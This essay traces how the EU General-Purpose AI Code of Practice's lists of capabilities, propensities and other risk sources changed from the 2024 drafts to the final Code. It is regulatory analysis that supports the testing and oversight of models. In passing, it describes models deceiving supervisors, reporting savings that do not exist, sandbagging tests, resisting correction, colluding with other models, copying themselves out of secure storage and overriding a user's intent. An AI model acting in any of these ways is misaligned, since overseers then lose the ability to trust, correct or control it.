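That capability was also added in March, but the idea was already in the December draft. There, the chairs listed harm from such control among the additional risks for providers to consider, and access to physical systems among the affordances. The March draft removed the wording about harm from the risks. A provider can test the capability in a simulated factory or power plant even if it knows of no customer who plans to connect the model to a real one.

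The last addition, in July, was "capabilities that could cause the persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights". It describes a harm, whereas the other entries describe things a model can do, such as plan, persuade or copy itself. Providers therefore have to work out which abilities might lead to that harm. The Code gives no examples, but two candidates are identifying strangers from photographs and inferring people's health or religion from what they post online.

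The entry is also hard to reconcile with the chairs' statement that capabilities are not risks in themselves. A model's ability to identify faces infringes nobody's rights until somebody uses it in a way that does. The words "persistent and serious" set a fairly high bar, but they too describe the harm rather than what a model can do. For a tester, this is the least useful entry on the list. Its main effect is to make providers think about rights at a stage where the other entries concern hacking, weapons and autonomy. It appeared after groups including CDT had complained about how the third draft treated fundamental rights.

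### What happened to the propensities

Most changes to the propensities were rewordings. The chairs added two in December and split an existing one in July, which created a tenth entry.

| Idea | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment | With human intent "and/or" values | With human intent "and" values | With human intent "or" values | Two entries: with human intent; with human values (e.g. disregard for fundamental rights) |
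| Harmful use of abilities | Tendency to deceive | Tendency to "deceive" | Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways (e.g. to manipulate or deceive) | Same |
| False information | Confabulation | Tendency to "hallucinate" | Same | Tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources |
| Bias | Bias | Discriminatory bias | Same | Same |
| Reliability | Lack of reliability and security | Same | Lack of performance reliability | Same |
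| Lawlessness | – | Acting without reasonable regard to legal duties or protected interests | Same | Same |
| Goals and power | "Goal-pursuing", resistance to goal modification, "power-seeking" | Same | "Harmful" added before "resistance" | Same |
| Collusion | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems "to do so" | "Colluding" with other AI models or systems | Same | Same |
| Failed coordination | – | Mis-coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems | Same | Same |
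| Number of entries | 7 | 9 | 9 | 10 |

The chairs reworded misalignment in every text. Read strictly, the December wording, "intent and values", covers only a model misaligned with both, so a provider could have argued that a model misaligned with just one did not qualify. The March text changed "and" to "or", which removed that argument. The July text lists the two as separate entries, which makes either kind of misalignment hard to overlook.

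Ignoring a user's intent and disregarding human values need different tests. Suppose a model deletes a landlord's evening appointments because it judges that he works too late. The aim may be good, but the model has ignored his intent, and testers can find this failure by comparing what he asked for with what the model did. Now suppose the landlord asks for advertisements that will put off tenants of a particular ethnic group, and the model writes them well. It has followed his intent but disregarded human values. To find this failure, testers need a standard that does not depend on the user's wishes, and people disagree about human values. The July example, disregard for fundamental rights, helps because the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which the Code cites in its objectives, gives testers a text to work from.

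The chairs added "lawlessness" in December and never changed its definition. The law generally places duties on people and companies, so the definition compares the model with a person in the same position. If a human letting agent would have to give notice before entering a flat, a model that controls the smart lock should show reasonable regard for the same duty. The definition also covers people's legally protected interests, which could matter where no specific duty applies. A useful test would offer the model an illegal shortcut without saying it is illegal, and measure how often the model takes it. Testers would first have to choose a legal system, since the Code does not specify one.

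The list included "colluding" from the start, but the November entry ended with "to do so", which seems to refer to the previous entry on pursuing goals, resisting modification and seeking power. The chairs deleted those words in December, so collusion now counts whatever its purpose. For example, two shopping models that quietly settle on a high price would qualify even if neither seeks power.

The other December addition covers conflict between models, the opposite of collusion. Two models that manage the same warehouse might each reorder the same stock, or keep cancelling each other's orders. Testing one model alone would not reveal collusion or conflict, so the provider has to run several together. Ideally these include models from other companies, because its model will interact with them once customers use it.

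The July additions to "hallucinate" cover failures that a quiz on facts would miss. A model can spread misinformation without inventing anything, for example by repeating a popular myth from its training data. It can also give a correct answer but obscure the source, for example by giving medical advice without disclosing that it comes from a manufacturer's brochure. To catch obscured sources, testers have to check that the model's citations support its answer.

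Adding "harmful" to resistance in March also changed what a provider has to test. It now has to compare how the model responds to an authorised correction by the provider's engineers with how it responds to an outsider's attempt at misuse, rather than just trying to change the model's goals and recording how strongly it resists. Averaging the two results would hide the problem with a model that resists both.

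Two other edits made entries narrower. "Bias" became "discriminatory bias", which covers the unequal treatment of people but not other systematic leanings, such as a preference for long answers. "Lack of reliability and security" became "lack of performance reliability", and security moved to the affordances. That move was sensible because a poorly protected server is not a propensity of the model.

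### Deception, as an ability and a habit

The chairs listed deception as both a capability and a propensity in November, as a propensity alone in December, and as both again from March. They gave no reason for either change.

The November draft gave providers reason to run two kinds of test for deception. To measure the ability, testers instruct the model to mislead someone, such as by convincing a volunteer that a false story is true, and record how often it succeeds. To measure the tendency, they give no such instruction. They might ask a model that handles purchasing to meet an impossible savings target, and check whether it reports savings that do not exist. The results can differ because a model may be good at lying but almost never do it, or may lie often but unconvincingly.

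In December, the chairs removed deception from the list of capabilities but kept "persuasion and manipulation", which would have covered much of the same skill. This still left a gap, because a company might have found that its model rarely lied in ordinary use and not tested how well it could lie when a fraudster told it to.

In the December draft, the chairs stopped listing deception as a capability but strengthened the testing for it as a propensity. The first draft's rule on elicitation covered only capabilities. In December the chairs added propensities and effects, and asked providers to use methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming in a test, which testers call "sandbagging". The chairs may have removed deception from the capabilities because they thought "persuasion and manipulation" was enough, or simply because they wanted to remove a duplicate.

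The March draft restored the capability to deceive and replaced the propensity "Tendency to 'deceive'" with "Tendency to deploy capabilities in harmful ways". The new wording is much broader because it applies to every listed capability. A model that uses its hacking skills on a company's network without permission shows this tendency, even if it is open about what it is doing. The disadvantage is that deception became one of two examples in a general entry, so a provider in a hurry might test only for manipulation.

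The third draft was the first to define "deception". The definition covers grammatical variations, so it also applies to the verb "deceive" in the lists. The same draft removed the quotation marks around "deceive" but kept them around "hallucinate", "colluding" and "power-seeking", which the chairs never defined. The quotation marks were probably meant to avoid suggesting that models have human intentions, and a definition probably did this better.

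Deception is defined as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs, whether or not there is any intention to mislead. Taken literally, this could include a model that gives everyone the same wrong dose for a medicine because of an error in its training data. Most people would call that a mistake, and it fits better under the entry on hallucination and misinformation. Testers who count such cases as deception will report more deception in the same model than testers who do not, so a provider should state whether it counted them.

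It is better to list deception as both a capability and a propensity, because it contributes to two of the specified risks in different ways. For harmful manipulation, the model's ability to deceive on behalf of someone running a campaign matters most. For loss of control, the worry is that a model will mislead the people supervising it without being asked to. Listing the capability also helps providers that use risk tiers. Under the final Code, they must define those tiers in terms of capabilities and may add propensities, so a tier based solely on how often a model deceives people would not comply.

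### Automated AI research, from risk to capability

The November draft listed "Automated use of models for AI Research and Development" among the six types of risk that every signatory would have had to treat as systemic. The chairs were concerned that such use could greatly increase the pace of AI development, with unpredictable results. The draft's list of capabilities included a related but narrower one, the ability to train other models.

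The chairs made automated research a capability in December. The closest they came to publishing a reason was a general statement about capabilities and risks. For one draft, the list covered the idea twice, because it also included "ability to train and develop itself or other models" a few lines above the new entry. The chairs removed this phrase in March, presumably because automated research already covers it.

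Reclassifying automated research from a type of risk to a capability changes what a provider has to find out. If it had remained a type of risk, the provider would have had to analyse it separately, from how it could cause harm to the level at which the risk became intolerable. Much of the evidence would have been about the company, such as how much of its research it had handed over to models and how much faster the work was going. Now the provider has to test the model. Testers might have it reproduce a published experiment or speed up a training program, and compare the results with those of human engineers. The provider then considers what a good score means for other risks, chiefly loss of control.

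In December, the chairs still wrote that loss of human oversight "includes" automated research capabilities which could greatly accelerate AI development. In March, they restored the name "loss of control", because stakeholders had found it clearer, and again wrote that the risk includes such capabilities. They no longer mentioned speed and were instead concerned that new models could emerge without adequate safeguards. Both versions describe a capability as part of a risk, which contradicts what the chairs had said in December. Only the final Code keeps the two separate. There, loss of control means that humans lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and the risk "may emerge from" a model's autonomously creating or improving AI systems.

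This is tidier but covers less of the original worry. Suppose a company's models double the speed of its research while engineers check every result. That would clearly have fallen within a listed risk in the first draft. In the final Code, the speed matters to loss of control only if it makes the models harder to direct or shut down, for instance because the engineers can no longer check the work properly.

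The final Code still requires signatories to report to the AI Office on the use of models in AI development, which was the subject of the November entry. Before placing a model on the market, a signatory must describe how it has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing other models. It must also outline how it plans to develop the model further over the next six months, and whether other AI systems will help.

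## Did the third heading really widen?

The third list stayed almost the same length while the lists of capabilities and propensities grew. It covers other factors, such as which tools a model can access, how its provider releases it and how many people use it. The chairs listed twelve of these factors in November 2024 and thirteen in each later text. They made their last substantive changes to the entries in March 2025, four months before they published the final heading, "Model affordances and other systemic risk sources". That heading sounds wider than the earlier ones because almost anything could be an "other" source, but the July list has the same thirteen entries as the March list, with small edits.

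### The headings and definitions

The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* already had "affordances" in the heading, which was "Model affordances and socio-technical context". "Socio-technical" is an academic word for how people, institutions and technology shape one another. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* replaces "socio-technical context" with "deployment context", which suggests the places where people use a model rather than society at large. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* uses "contextual factors", which could mean either.

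| Text | Words after "Model affordances and" | What the group covers | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | "socio-technical context" | Factors beyond capabilities and propensities, namely inputs, configurations and contextual elements | 12 |
| Second draft | "deployment context" | Same | 13 |
| Third draft | "contextual factors" | Model properties, configurations and the context in which the provider markets the model | 13 |
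| Final Code | "other systemic risk sources" | Same | 13 |

The November total includes a last line on feedback loops, which has no bullet point, probably because of a formatting slip.

The 2024 definition covered almost anything else that could affect the risk, so it included the idea behind "other systemic risk sources" eight months before the heading did.

In March, the chairs replaced this definition with one that names three components. They dropped "inputs" and added "model properties". Read strictly, the new definition is narrower, because the only context it covers is the one in which the provider puts the model on the market. The number of criminals who would like to misuse a model is not obviously part of that context, but the chairs kept it on the list.

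The July heading fits the list better than "contextual factors" did. For example, how well anyone can explain a model's behaviour depends largely on the model rather than its context. This may be why the chairs changed the heading, though they published no reason. The sentence that introduces all three lists in the final appendix still refers to "contextual factors". Both phrases cover the same thirteen entries, so the new heading did not widen the category.

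The chairs did more to widen the group in March, when they dropped the 2024 distinction between sources that "may cause" systemic risk and those that only "may influence" it. They treated all of them as potential sources, so a provider can no longer argue that its release strategy only influences a risk that comes from elsewhere.

In July, the chairs also made it clearer that the list is not exhaustive. Both 2024 drafts introduce the entries with "These include", and both have a recital that calls the taxonomy non-exhaustive. The March list has neither wording, although a separate measure makes it a minimum. In the final appendix, Samwald and colleagues brought back "include" and described the sources as "non-exhaustive". A provider therefore cannot dismiss a factor just because the chairs did not list it. But the change applies equally to capabilities and propensities, so it did not widen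 the third group in particular.

### Matching the entries

The table shortens the entries. Brackets show where the chairs put an idea when it was on another list.

| Idea | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Tools, including other models | Computational power and physical systems added | Other AI systems added | Same |
| Scalability | (capability) | (capability) | Scalability | Same |
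| Modalities | Modalities, including novel and combined ones | Same | (capability) | (capability) |
| Release | Release and distribution strategies | Same | Same | Same |
| Oversight | Human oversight | Level of human oversight | Same | Same |
| Guardrails | Potential to remove guardrails | Same | Vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails | Same |
| Theft and leaks | Model exfiltration | Same | Vulnerability to model exfiltration | Same |
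| Infrastructure | ("security", a propensity) | ("security", a propensity) | Lack of infrastructure security | Lack of "appropriate" infrastructure security |
| Users | Number of business users and end-users | Same | End-users of systems built on the model added | Same |
| Attack and defence | Offence-defence balance, including "bad actors" | Same | Offence-defence balance, including "malicious actors" | Same |
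| Vulnerable surroundings | Societal vulnerability or adaptation | Societal and environmental vulnerability | Vulnerability of the specific environment affected | Same |
| Explainability | Lack of explainability or transparency | Same | Same, for the "model" | Lack of "appropriate" model explainability or transparency |
| Maturity | Technology readiness | Same | – | – |
| Feedback | Feedback loops | – | – | – |
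| Other AI | – | Interactions with other AI models or systems | Same | Same |
| Weaknesses | – | Model limitations, inadequacies or potential failures | – | – |
| Unsuitable use | – | – | "Inadequate" use of the model | "Inappropriate" use of the model |
| Number of entries | 12 | 13 | 13 | 13 |

Ten of the second draft's thirteen entries are still on the final list, although the chairs reworded most of them. The chairs removed modalities, technology readiness and model limitations in March. The final list has scalability, infrastructure security and unsuitable use instead.

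The chairs reclassified modalities as a capability, which makes sense because understanding video or producing speech is something a model can do. But a provider can also switch such an ability off. If a company trains a model that can imitate voices but offers customers only text, the model has the capability without the affordance, and that limit on access matters a good deal to the risk of telephone fraud. The chairs listed both the capability and the affordance for tools and physical systems, but only the capability for modalities.

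Scalability moved in the opposite direction. The March examples are processing large amounts of data, answering quickly and running many copies at once. These all depend partly on the hardware behind the model, so the new position is better, though the entry now overlaps with the one on computational power.

Security came from the list of propensities, where the chairs never explained which kind of security they meant. If they meant poorly protected servers, the new entry on infrastructure covers it. They may instead have meant that outsiders can easily manipulate the model itself, which is closer to the entry on guardrails.

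The two entries that disappeared altogether in March both concerned products that are not good enough for their purpose. Technology readiness meant how mature a technology is "within a given application context", and model limitations included inadequacies and potential failures. The new entry on unsuitable use partly overlaps with them, since its example is using a model for applications that do not suit its capabilities or propensities.

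For instance, a hospital might use a general chatbot to decide which patients a doctor sees first. Under the December draft, the provider would have considered whether such technology was ready for emergency wards and where this model was weak. Under the final list, it considers whether the hospital is using the model inappropriately, so the focus moves from the provider's product to the customer's choice. If the provider had marketed the model to hospitals for this job, the new entry would fit badly, and the provider would have to rely on "lack of performance reliability", which is on the list of propensities. Hugging Face had criticised the first draft for a "context-agnostic" approach and is unlikely to have welcomed the change.

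The chairs had already removed feedback loops in December. The first draft refers to loops "in the use of data, model, and inferences". For example, a lender might train each new model on the last one's decisions, which would reinforce an early mistake about a neighbourhood. The same draft also mentions feedback loops among the ways a harm can unfold, so the chairs may have seen the entry as a duplicate. In the December revision they also added "Interactions with other AI models or systems", which covers only loops that involve more than one model.

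### The model, its release and the world

It would be convenient to call these thirteen entries the non-model factors, but that is only loosely true. They fall roughly into four groups:

- Some describe the model, or depend heavily on how the provider built it, such as explainability and vulnerability to the removal of guardrails.
- Others describe how the provider releases and runs the model, such as the distribution strategy, access to tools and the security of the infrastructure.
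- The number of users and inappropriate use depend on what customers do.
- The offence-defence balance and the vulnerability of the affected environment describe the world outside. (The offence-defence balance is the question of whether a technology helps attackers more than it helps the people defending against them.)

Several entries belong in more than one group. The level of human oversight depends on how the provider designs its service and on whether a customer's staff read the output before acting on it. A model may be hard to explain because of how neural networks work, which is a research problem, or because the provider hides the model's reasoning, which it could choose to change.

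The heading separates "model affordances" from "other systemic risk sources", but the chairs did not mark which entries belong to which group. The best evidence is in the third draft, where a measure on training gives "network, internet, or hardware access" as examples of affordances. On that reading, only the first entry, on access to tools, computational power and physical systems, is clearly an affordance, and most of the rest would be "other systemic risk sources".

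This matters because the final Code often uses "affordances" alone. For example, it lets a provider skip evaluation by independent outsiders if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. One condition is that the provider knows of no difference in characteristics, such as affordances, that could foreseeably materially increase the risk. Suppose the new model is nearly identical to the old one but has fifty times as many users. If the number of users is not an affordance, the provider might leave it out of the comparison. A broader condition also requires that there are no other reasonable grounds to believe the risk has materially increased, so the ambiguity probably does little harm here.

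### Rewordings that narrowed the entries

In March, "potential to remove guardrails", which follows recital 110 of the AI Act, became "vulnerability to adversarial removal of guardrails". The new wording adds an attacker and makes the risk source easier to test, because testers can measure how much time, money or skill the attacker needs. The final Code provides for such tests elsewhere, where it requires safety measures to withstand "adversarial pressure" such as jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions) and fine-tuning attacks (training the model further to weaken those restrictions).

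The drawback of the final wording is that it covers accidents less clearly. Suppose an insurance company trains a model further on its own claims letters and finds that the model now refuses fewer harmful requests. The older wording was loose enough to include this case, but the final entry does not clearly cover it because nobody attacked the model.

The entry "Model exfiltration" also changed from an event to a vulnerability. Exfiltration means getting a model out of its secure storage, whether a thief takes it, an employee leaks it, or the model copies itself out. Under the old wording, a provider that had never lost a model could have said that the source was absent. A vulnerability can exist for years before anyone exploits it, so listing it is more useful for preventing exfiltration.

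The entry on vulnerable surroundings changed in every draft. The November wording, "societal vulnerability or adaptation", oddly treated adaptation as a source of risk, although a society that adapts well, for example by teaching people to recognise cloned voices, is usually safer. In December, the chairs removed adaptation and added the environment, with "extensive resource exploitation" as one example. In March, they limited the entry to the "specific environment" the model might affect, whether social or ecological. Under this wording, a provider whose model is popular with schools can study schools without having to assess how fragile society is as a whole. The electricity and water that a model consumes no longer have an obvious place in the entry, although risks to the environment appear elsewhere in the final appendix.

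In July, the chairs added "appropriate" to the entries on explainability and infrastructure security. Nobody can fully explain how a large model reaches its answers, so under the earlier wording the explainability entry applied to every model and did not distinguish between them. The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. A provider now has to ask whether it understands the model well enough for that purpose. This is a fairer question, but it gives the provider more room to decide that its understanding is sufficient.

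The same definition works badly for "inappropriate use", which replaced "inadequate use" in July. Taken literally, it would make it inappropriate for a bakery to write its menus with a chatbot, because menus don't help assess systemic risk. The chairs obviously meant "inappropriate" in its ordinary sense.

The entry on user numbers is an exception, because the March wording broadened it to include people who use the model through another company's product. A provider with 300 business customers may reach 40 million people this way. Since reach is part of the AI Act's definition of systemic risk, this may well be the most important change of wording on the list.

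### One model released in two ways

Suppose a company has trained a model that writes persuasive messages in every EU language, and the risk is that somebody uses it to manipulate voters on a large scale. The company could keep the model on its own servers and give customers access through an interface, where it can record requests, filter answers and close accounts. Or it could publish the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training, so that anybody can download the model and run it on their own computers. The model has the same capabilities and propensities in both cases, so any difference in the assessment must come from the third list.

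Most of the ten entries that the second draft and the final Code share already distinguish the two releases:

- The release strategy differs by definition.
- Guardrails are weaker after a download. Through the interface, a campaigner has to trick the model and avoid being noticed. With the weights, the same person can retrain the model until it stops refusing and can remove any filter that runs alongside it.
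- The company loses sight of its users. It can count accounts on the interface, but a single download may serve one student or a firm with a million customers.
- Oversight and access also pass to whoever runs the copy. That person decides how much computing power the model gets, which tools it can use and which other AI systems it works with.

Some entries don't count against publishing the weights. Transparency improves because outside researchers can download the model and examine it directly. Exfiltration stops being a concern because anyone can get the weights without stealing them, so the final Code requires security measures only until the provider publishes the weights or securely deletes them. Removing the risk of theft this way does not make the public safer, since anyone who would have stolen the weights can now download them.

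The offence-defence balance could shift towards offence or defence. More manipulators would have the model, but election authorities and social media platforms could use it to train software that recognises its style. The vulnerability of the environment hardly changes, because a small country in the week before an election is equally exposed to a flood of false messages however the sender got the model.

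The two lists differ in the three entries that the chairs replaced.

| Entry | List | Monitored interface | Downloadable weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modalities | Second draft | Text | Text |
| Technology readiness | Second draft | Depends on the application | Largely the same |
| Model limitations | Second draft | The model's known weaknesses | The same weaknesses |
| Scalability | Final Code | The company can cap the number of messages | Only the user's hardware sets a limit |
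| Infrastructure security | Final Code | The company's servers protect the weights | Users protect their own copies, or fail to |
| Inappropriate use | Final Code | The company can detect and stop some of it | The company can forbid it in the licence but will rarely see it |

The entries added to the third heading give different results for the two releases, while those removed from it give much the same result for both. Scalability matters most for this model. The second draft listed it as a capability, so the company could reasonably have assessed it once and used the answer for either release. Under the final list, the company has to consider that a user with enough hardware could have a downloaded model write ten million messages overnight, while a customer of the interface would run into a limit.

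So the final list separates the two releases better, though it would probably not reverse the overall result. A careful provider using the second draft would already have found that publishing the weights made manipulation easier to carry out and harder to stop. The final list gives the provider more specific reasons for that finding. A company that offered both the interface and the download could not assess only the safer one, because "model" in the final glossary generally covers all the versions that together make up the systemic risk, including the most advanced and the most widely used.

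### Factors that providers cannot control or measure

A provider could object that it cannot control much of this list or measure some of it. It does choose its own release strategy, and Samwald and colleagues give holding back the weights at first as an example of a safety measure. It also controls the security of its own servers. But a provider cannot decide how many people want to manipulate an election, or how fragile a river ecosystem is.

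The chairs had considered the problem by the second draft, in December. One of their criteria for choosing systemic risks was that model providers could meaningfully assess them. They added that a provider might sometimes be able to assess a risk without being able to reduce it. This distinction is sensible, because being unable to reduce a risk is no reason to ignore it. The chairs removed the criterion in March, along with their other practical considerations, because these might change or depend on a signatory's circumstances.

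The final Code answers the objection partly through recital (b), the "Principle of Contextual Risk Assessment and Mitigation". There, signatories recognise that the chapter is relevant only to providers of models and not to AI systems, meaning the finished products that contain them. They also recognise that their assessment should cover three things outside the model, as far as they can reasonably foresee them:

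- the architecture of the system that contains the model;
- other software that somebody may combine with it;
- the computing resources available when it runs.

The last of these can make a large difference to test results, because a model given more computing time per question can often solve harder problems. A company that tests with a small allowance may therefore underestimate what a wealthy customer could do with the model.

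This principle developed slowly. In both 2024 drafts, the recital said only that providers could often assess some risks best by considering how somebody might build the model into a system. In March, the chairs added the three specific elements and the limit of reasonable foreseeability, and justified them by their importance to the model's "capabilities and safeguards". In July, they replaced this phrase with the broader "effects". They also removed a sentence about providers that build AI systems with their own models. A measure in the final Code instead requires those providers to monitor the model as part of any such system they offer or use.

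Recital (b) addresses only part of the objection. Its three elements are all technical, and a provider can often learn about them by asking its customers. It omits attackers, vulnerable communities and ecosystems, which are the hardest entries to measure.

Other parts of the final Code let a provider work from stated assumptions about attackers. When it plans its security, the provider has to name the kinds of attacker it wants to stop. The glossary describes one kind as a group comparable to about ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on a single operation. When it tests for misuse, the provider has to be at least as good at drawing out the model's abilities as the people who might misuse it. It therefore has to decide how skilled those people are likely to be, but it doesn't have to count them.

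The reporting duties are similarly realistic. A provider has to explain its uncertainties and assumptions about how people will use the model and build it into systems. It also has to keep a detailed description of how the model fits into those systems, but only "insofar as the Signatory is aware". Its estimates of risk may be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". These rules greatly weaken the objection about measurement, since a provider can comply by making a reasoned estimate and admitting what it does not know. Their weakness is that a provider can have less to describe by asking its customers fewer questions.

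The objection is strongest for published weights, and the chairs made some allowance for this. In the third draft, they dropped a duty to monitor retired models, which they said "seemed hard to implement especially for open-weights models". They also removed a separate duty to document user numbers, writing that the Act did not require it and that providers of proprietary models probably kept such records anyway. A provider that has published its weights probably has no such records. It would have to estimate how many people its model reaches from indirect evidence, such as market surveys or signs of the model in software repositories, known malware and public forums.

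## How did the list's role in risk assessment change?

The chairs changed how signatories use the risk sources each time they revised the Code. Under the first draft, signatories would have measured and ranked the sources. Under the final Code, they use them mainly to decide which risks count as systemic, beyond the four that every signatory must assess. Signatories therefore use the list near the start of a risk assessment, where mistakes are harder to catch because a company is unlikely to test for a risk it has not identified.

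All four texts distinguish between identifying which systemic risks a model might pose and then analysing how each could come about, how probable it is and how bad it would be.

| Text | Sources when identifying risks | Sources when analysing risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Optional | Signatories map them and give each an indicator and a tier |
| Second draft | No stated role | Signatories "commit to considering" them, though a later measure says "may" |
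| Third draft | One consideration among several for choosing further risks; compulsory in every risk scenario | Risk estimates draw on the scenarios |
| Final Code | Signatories analyse them to decide which further risks are systemic | The findings feed into risk modelling |

### The rule in each text

Under Measure 6 of the *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories were to draw from the whole taxonomy "as a basis" for assessing and mitigating risk. When identifying risks, they had to use the listed types of risk, but referring to the rest of the taxonomy, including the sources, was optional ("may").

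Using the sources became compulsory at the next stage. Signatories would have had to set an indicator for each relevant source, such as the share of test programs in which a model finds a serious flaw, and forecast when they would develop a model that triggered it. This would have been a heavy burden, because "other sources of risk" included matters such as the offence-defence balance, which is hard to quantify.

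The chairs dropped the indicators in December and brought them back in March, but attached them to tiers of risk rather than to individual sources.

Under the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, signatories would have used the sources to analyse risks they had already identified (Commitment 8). The rule on identifying risks (Commitment 7) does not mention the sources. Signatories would have started from the selected risks and looked for others using the chairs' considerations, such as how fast a harm arrives and whether anybody can reverse it.

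It is unclear how firmly signatories had to use the list. Section 3.4 has them "commit to considering" the sources in their analysis, but Measure 8.1 says that they "may consider" them. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* says that providers "must commit to considering" them. That is the natural reading of section 3.4, but the section refers to Commitment 8 for the details, and there the list is optional. Measure 8.1 did require companies to find the sources of each risk, but they could have done so without the list. The mismatch may well have been an accident, since the chairs admitted that they had spent their time on individual provisions rather than on making all the parts fit together.

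The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* used the list in two ways. Signatories had to look for reasonably foreseeable risks beyond the compulsory ones, and could consider the listed sources, among other things, "as appropriate". They also had to write at least one scenario for every risk they selected, describing how the model could lead to the harm. Each scenario had to include the sources of the risk, based on "at least" the listed ones. This was the strictest rule for the compulsory risks, because a company describing a biological attack also had to say what about the model, or how it was released, would contribute.

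The final Code keeps the scenarios but requires only that they be "appropriate", including in number and level of detail, and no longer requires them to name sources. The main rule on using the list is now Measure 2.1, on identifying risks. The chairs thus gave the list more influence over which further risks a company assesses and less over how it describes the compulsory ones. The reduced influence over descriptions probably matters little in practice, since a scenario that doesn't mention what the model can do would not be much use.

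### From "elements" to a "factor"

The definition of a source changed along with its use. Both 2024 drafts defined sources as "elements" such as events and actors. In the final glossary, Samwald and colleagues define a source as "a factor" and give no examples. The first draft had already given "factors of risks" and "drivers of risks" as other names for sources.

"Factor" is the better word because a company can find a factor before anything has gone wrong. "Vulnerability to model exfiltration" is a better entry than "model exfiltration" for much the same reason. The list still covers actors and their intentions, because the entry on the offence-defence balance includes the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors.

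The new definition is also narrower in one respect. The 2024 drafts refer to elements that give rise to "risks", while the final glossary refers to "systemic risk". A factor that could cause only local harm therefore no longer counts as a source.

The instructions attached to the list are harder to compare. The earlier wording, "commit to considering", commits signatories to act, although a company could comply by having someone read the list and think about it. In the final appendix, the entries "are treated as non-exhaustive, potential systemic risk sources" for identifying risks. This wording classifies the entries but does not require signatories to do anything. Measure 2.1 creates the duty by requiring them to analyse "relevant characteristics" of each possible risk, "such as" its nature and sources.

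The glossary defines "including" as introducing a non-exhaustive set that is also the minimum required, and it extends its definitions to grammatical variations. Each of the three lists opens with "include", so a company that analyses sources should cover at least the listed entries that are relevant to the risk, and add any others it finds. This is a good answer to a company that could claim "such as" makes the sources only an example. On this reading, the final wording is at least as demanding as the second draft's, and no "may" weakens it.

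### Identifying the risks of a model that uses computers

Suppose a company has trained a model that can use a computer about as well as an office clerk, logging in to websites and filling in long forms without help. Under Measure 2.1, the company first lists the potentially systemic risks the model could pose. It works from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples to draw on, including economic security, privacy, critical infrastructure and the concentration of power.

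The company cannot compile this list from imagination alone. It has to take into account:

- information that does not depend on its own model, such as incident databases, forecasts and interviews with experts;
- what it knows about this model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses;
- relevant information from the AI Office, its scientific panel, or other initiatives that the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

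For example, the list might include the risk that fraudsters use thousands of copies of the model to file false claims for public benefits in several countries. It might also include the risk that the model misreads web pages and buys things its users did not want.

The company then analyses the nature and sources of each risk.

| Sources | False benefit claims | Wrong orders |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Computer use, autonomous operation, processing text and images together | Computer use |
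| Propensities | Lawlessness, if the model files claims that it has reason to think are false | Lack of performance reliability |
| Affordances and other sources | Scalability, removable guardrails, the number and motivation of fraudsters | Number of users, level of human oversight |

The appendix divides the characteristics that describe a risk's nature into three "essential" and six "contributing" ones. The essential characteristics repeat the Act's definition of systemic risk, so a risk that lacks any of them is not systemic. The contributing characteristics include speed, irreversibility and whether a few people can cause disproportionate damage.

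The false benefit claims look like a systemic risk. Older models could not complete such forms unaided, so the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities. A small group could submit the claims overnight, and benefit offices in several countries could lose a great deal of money before they noticed. This is plausible because of two risk sources: computer use, which lets one copy of the model file a claim, and scalability, which lets enough copies do so to cause a problem for a national budget.

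The wrong orders probably don't qualify. Much weaker models make the same mistakes, and customers can usually return the goods. If the user must also confirm each payment, human oversight will stop most errors. The company would have to reassess the risk if it removed the confirmation step and sold the model to hospitals for ordering medicines.

Finally, the company uses this analysis to identify the systemic risks. This is a matter of judgement, because the Code does not set a number of sources or a score that would make a risk systemic, and two honest companies could disagree about the benefit claims. For each risk it identifies as systemic, the company has to write scenarios, test the model, estimate the probability and severity of harm, and decide whether the risk is acceptable, while the risks it drops go through none of these steps.

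The AI Office has some means of checking. Before placing the model on the market, the company has to describe its identification process in a report to the AI Office. It also has to keep a record of key decisions and provide it on request. The Code does not specifically require the report to list the risks that the company considered and rejected, although these would show how seriously it had taken the sources.

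A careful company might also have identified the false claims under the second draft, which mentioned economic stability among the additional risks to consider. But it would not have been told to work through the sources before deciding, and computer use was not yet on the list.

### Four risks that do not depend on the list

Whatever the company concludes from its analysis, it has to add the four specified systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. A company whose model is built for office work cannot leave out biological attacks, even if the model has few relevant capabilities. Its assessment of that risk may be shorter, though, because scrutiny under the final Code should be proportionate to the risk.

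The chairs had in effect already done this part of the identification. According to the final appendix, they chose the four risks by considering the nature and sources of systemic risks. In the entry on loss of control, they also name several sources, including misalignment, self-reasoning, self-replication and resistance to goal modification. The company therefore assesses the computer-use model for cyber offence regardless of the list, but the list affects how it does so, because a hacker could use the same skills.

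The list matters most for risks that the Code does not specify, such as discrimination. In the second draft, large-scale illegal discrimination was a selected risk that arose "from model propensities", so companies had to assess it in any case. The third draft made this optional, and groups such as CDT objected. The final Code lists bias among the propensities but does not make discrimination a specified risk. Non-discrimination is now one of the examples that companies draw on when they compile their first list of risks. Whether a company identifies a discrimination risk therefore depends largely on how carefully it thinks about bias at that stage, and a careless company may wrongly conclude, without running any tests, that it has nothing to assess.

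The final Code also treats the two groups differently later, when a company decides what is acceptable. The company has to define tiers for the specified risks, but it may use different criteria for other risks if tiers are not suitable.

### Bringing out what the model can do

Capabilities, propensities and affordances also appear in rules that do not refer to the list. A company must cover all three when it monitors a model on the market and when it describes the model to the AI Office. When it decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must leave a safety margin for uncertainty about the risk sources, such as the possibility that the model becomes more capable after the tests.

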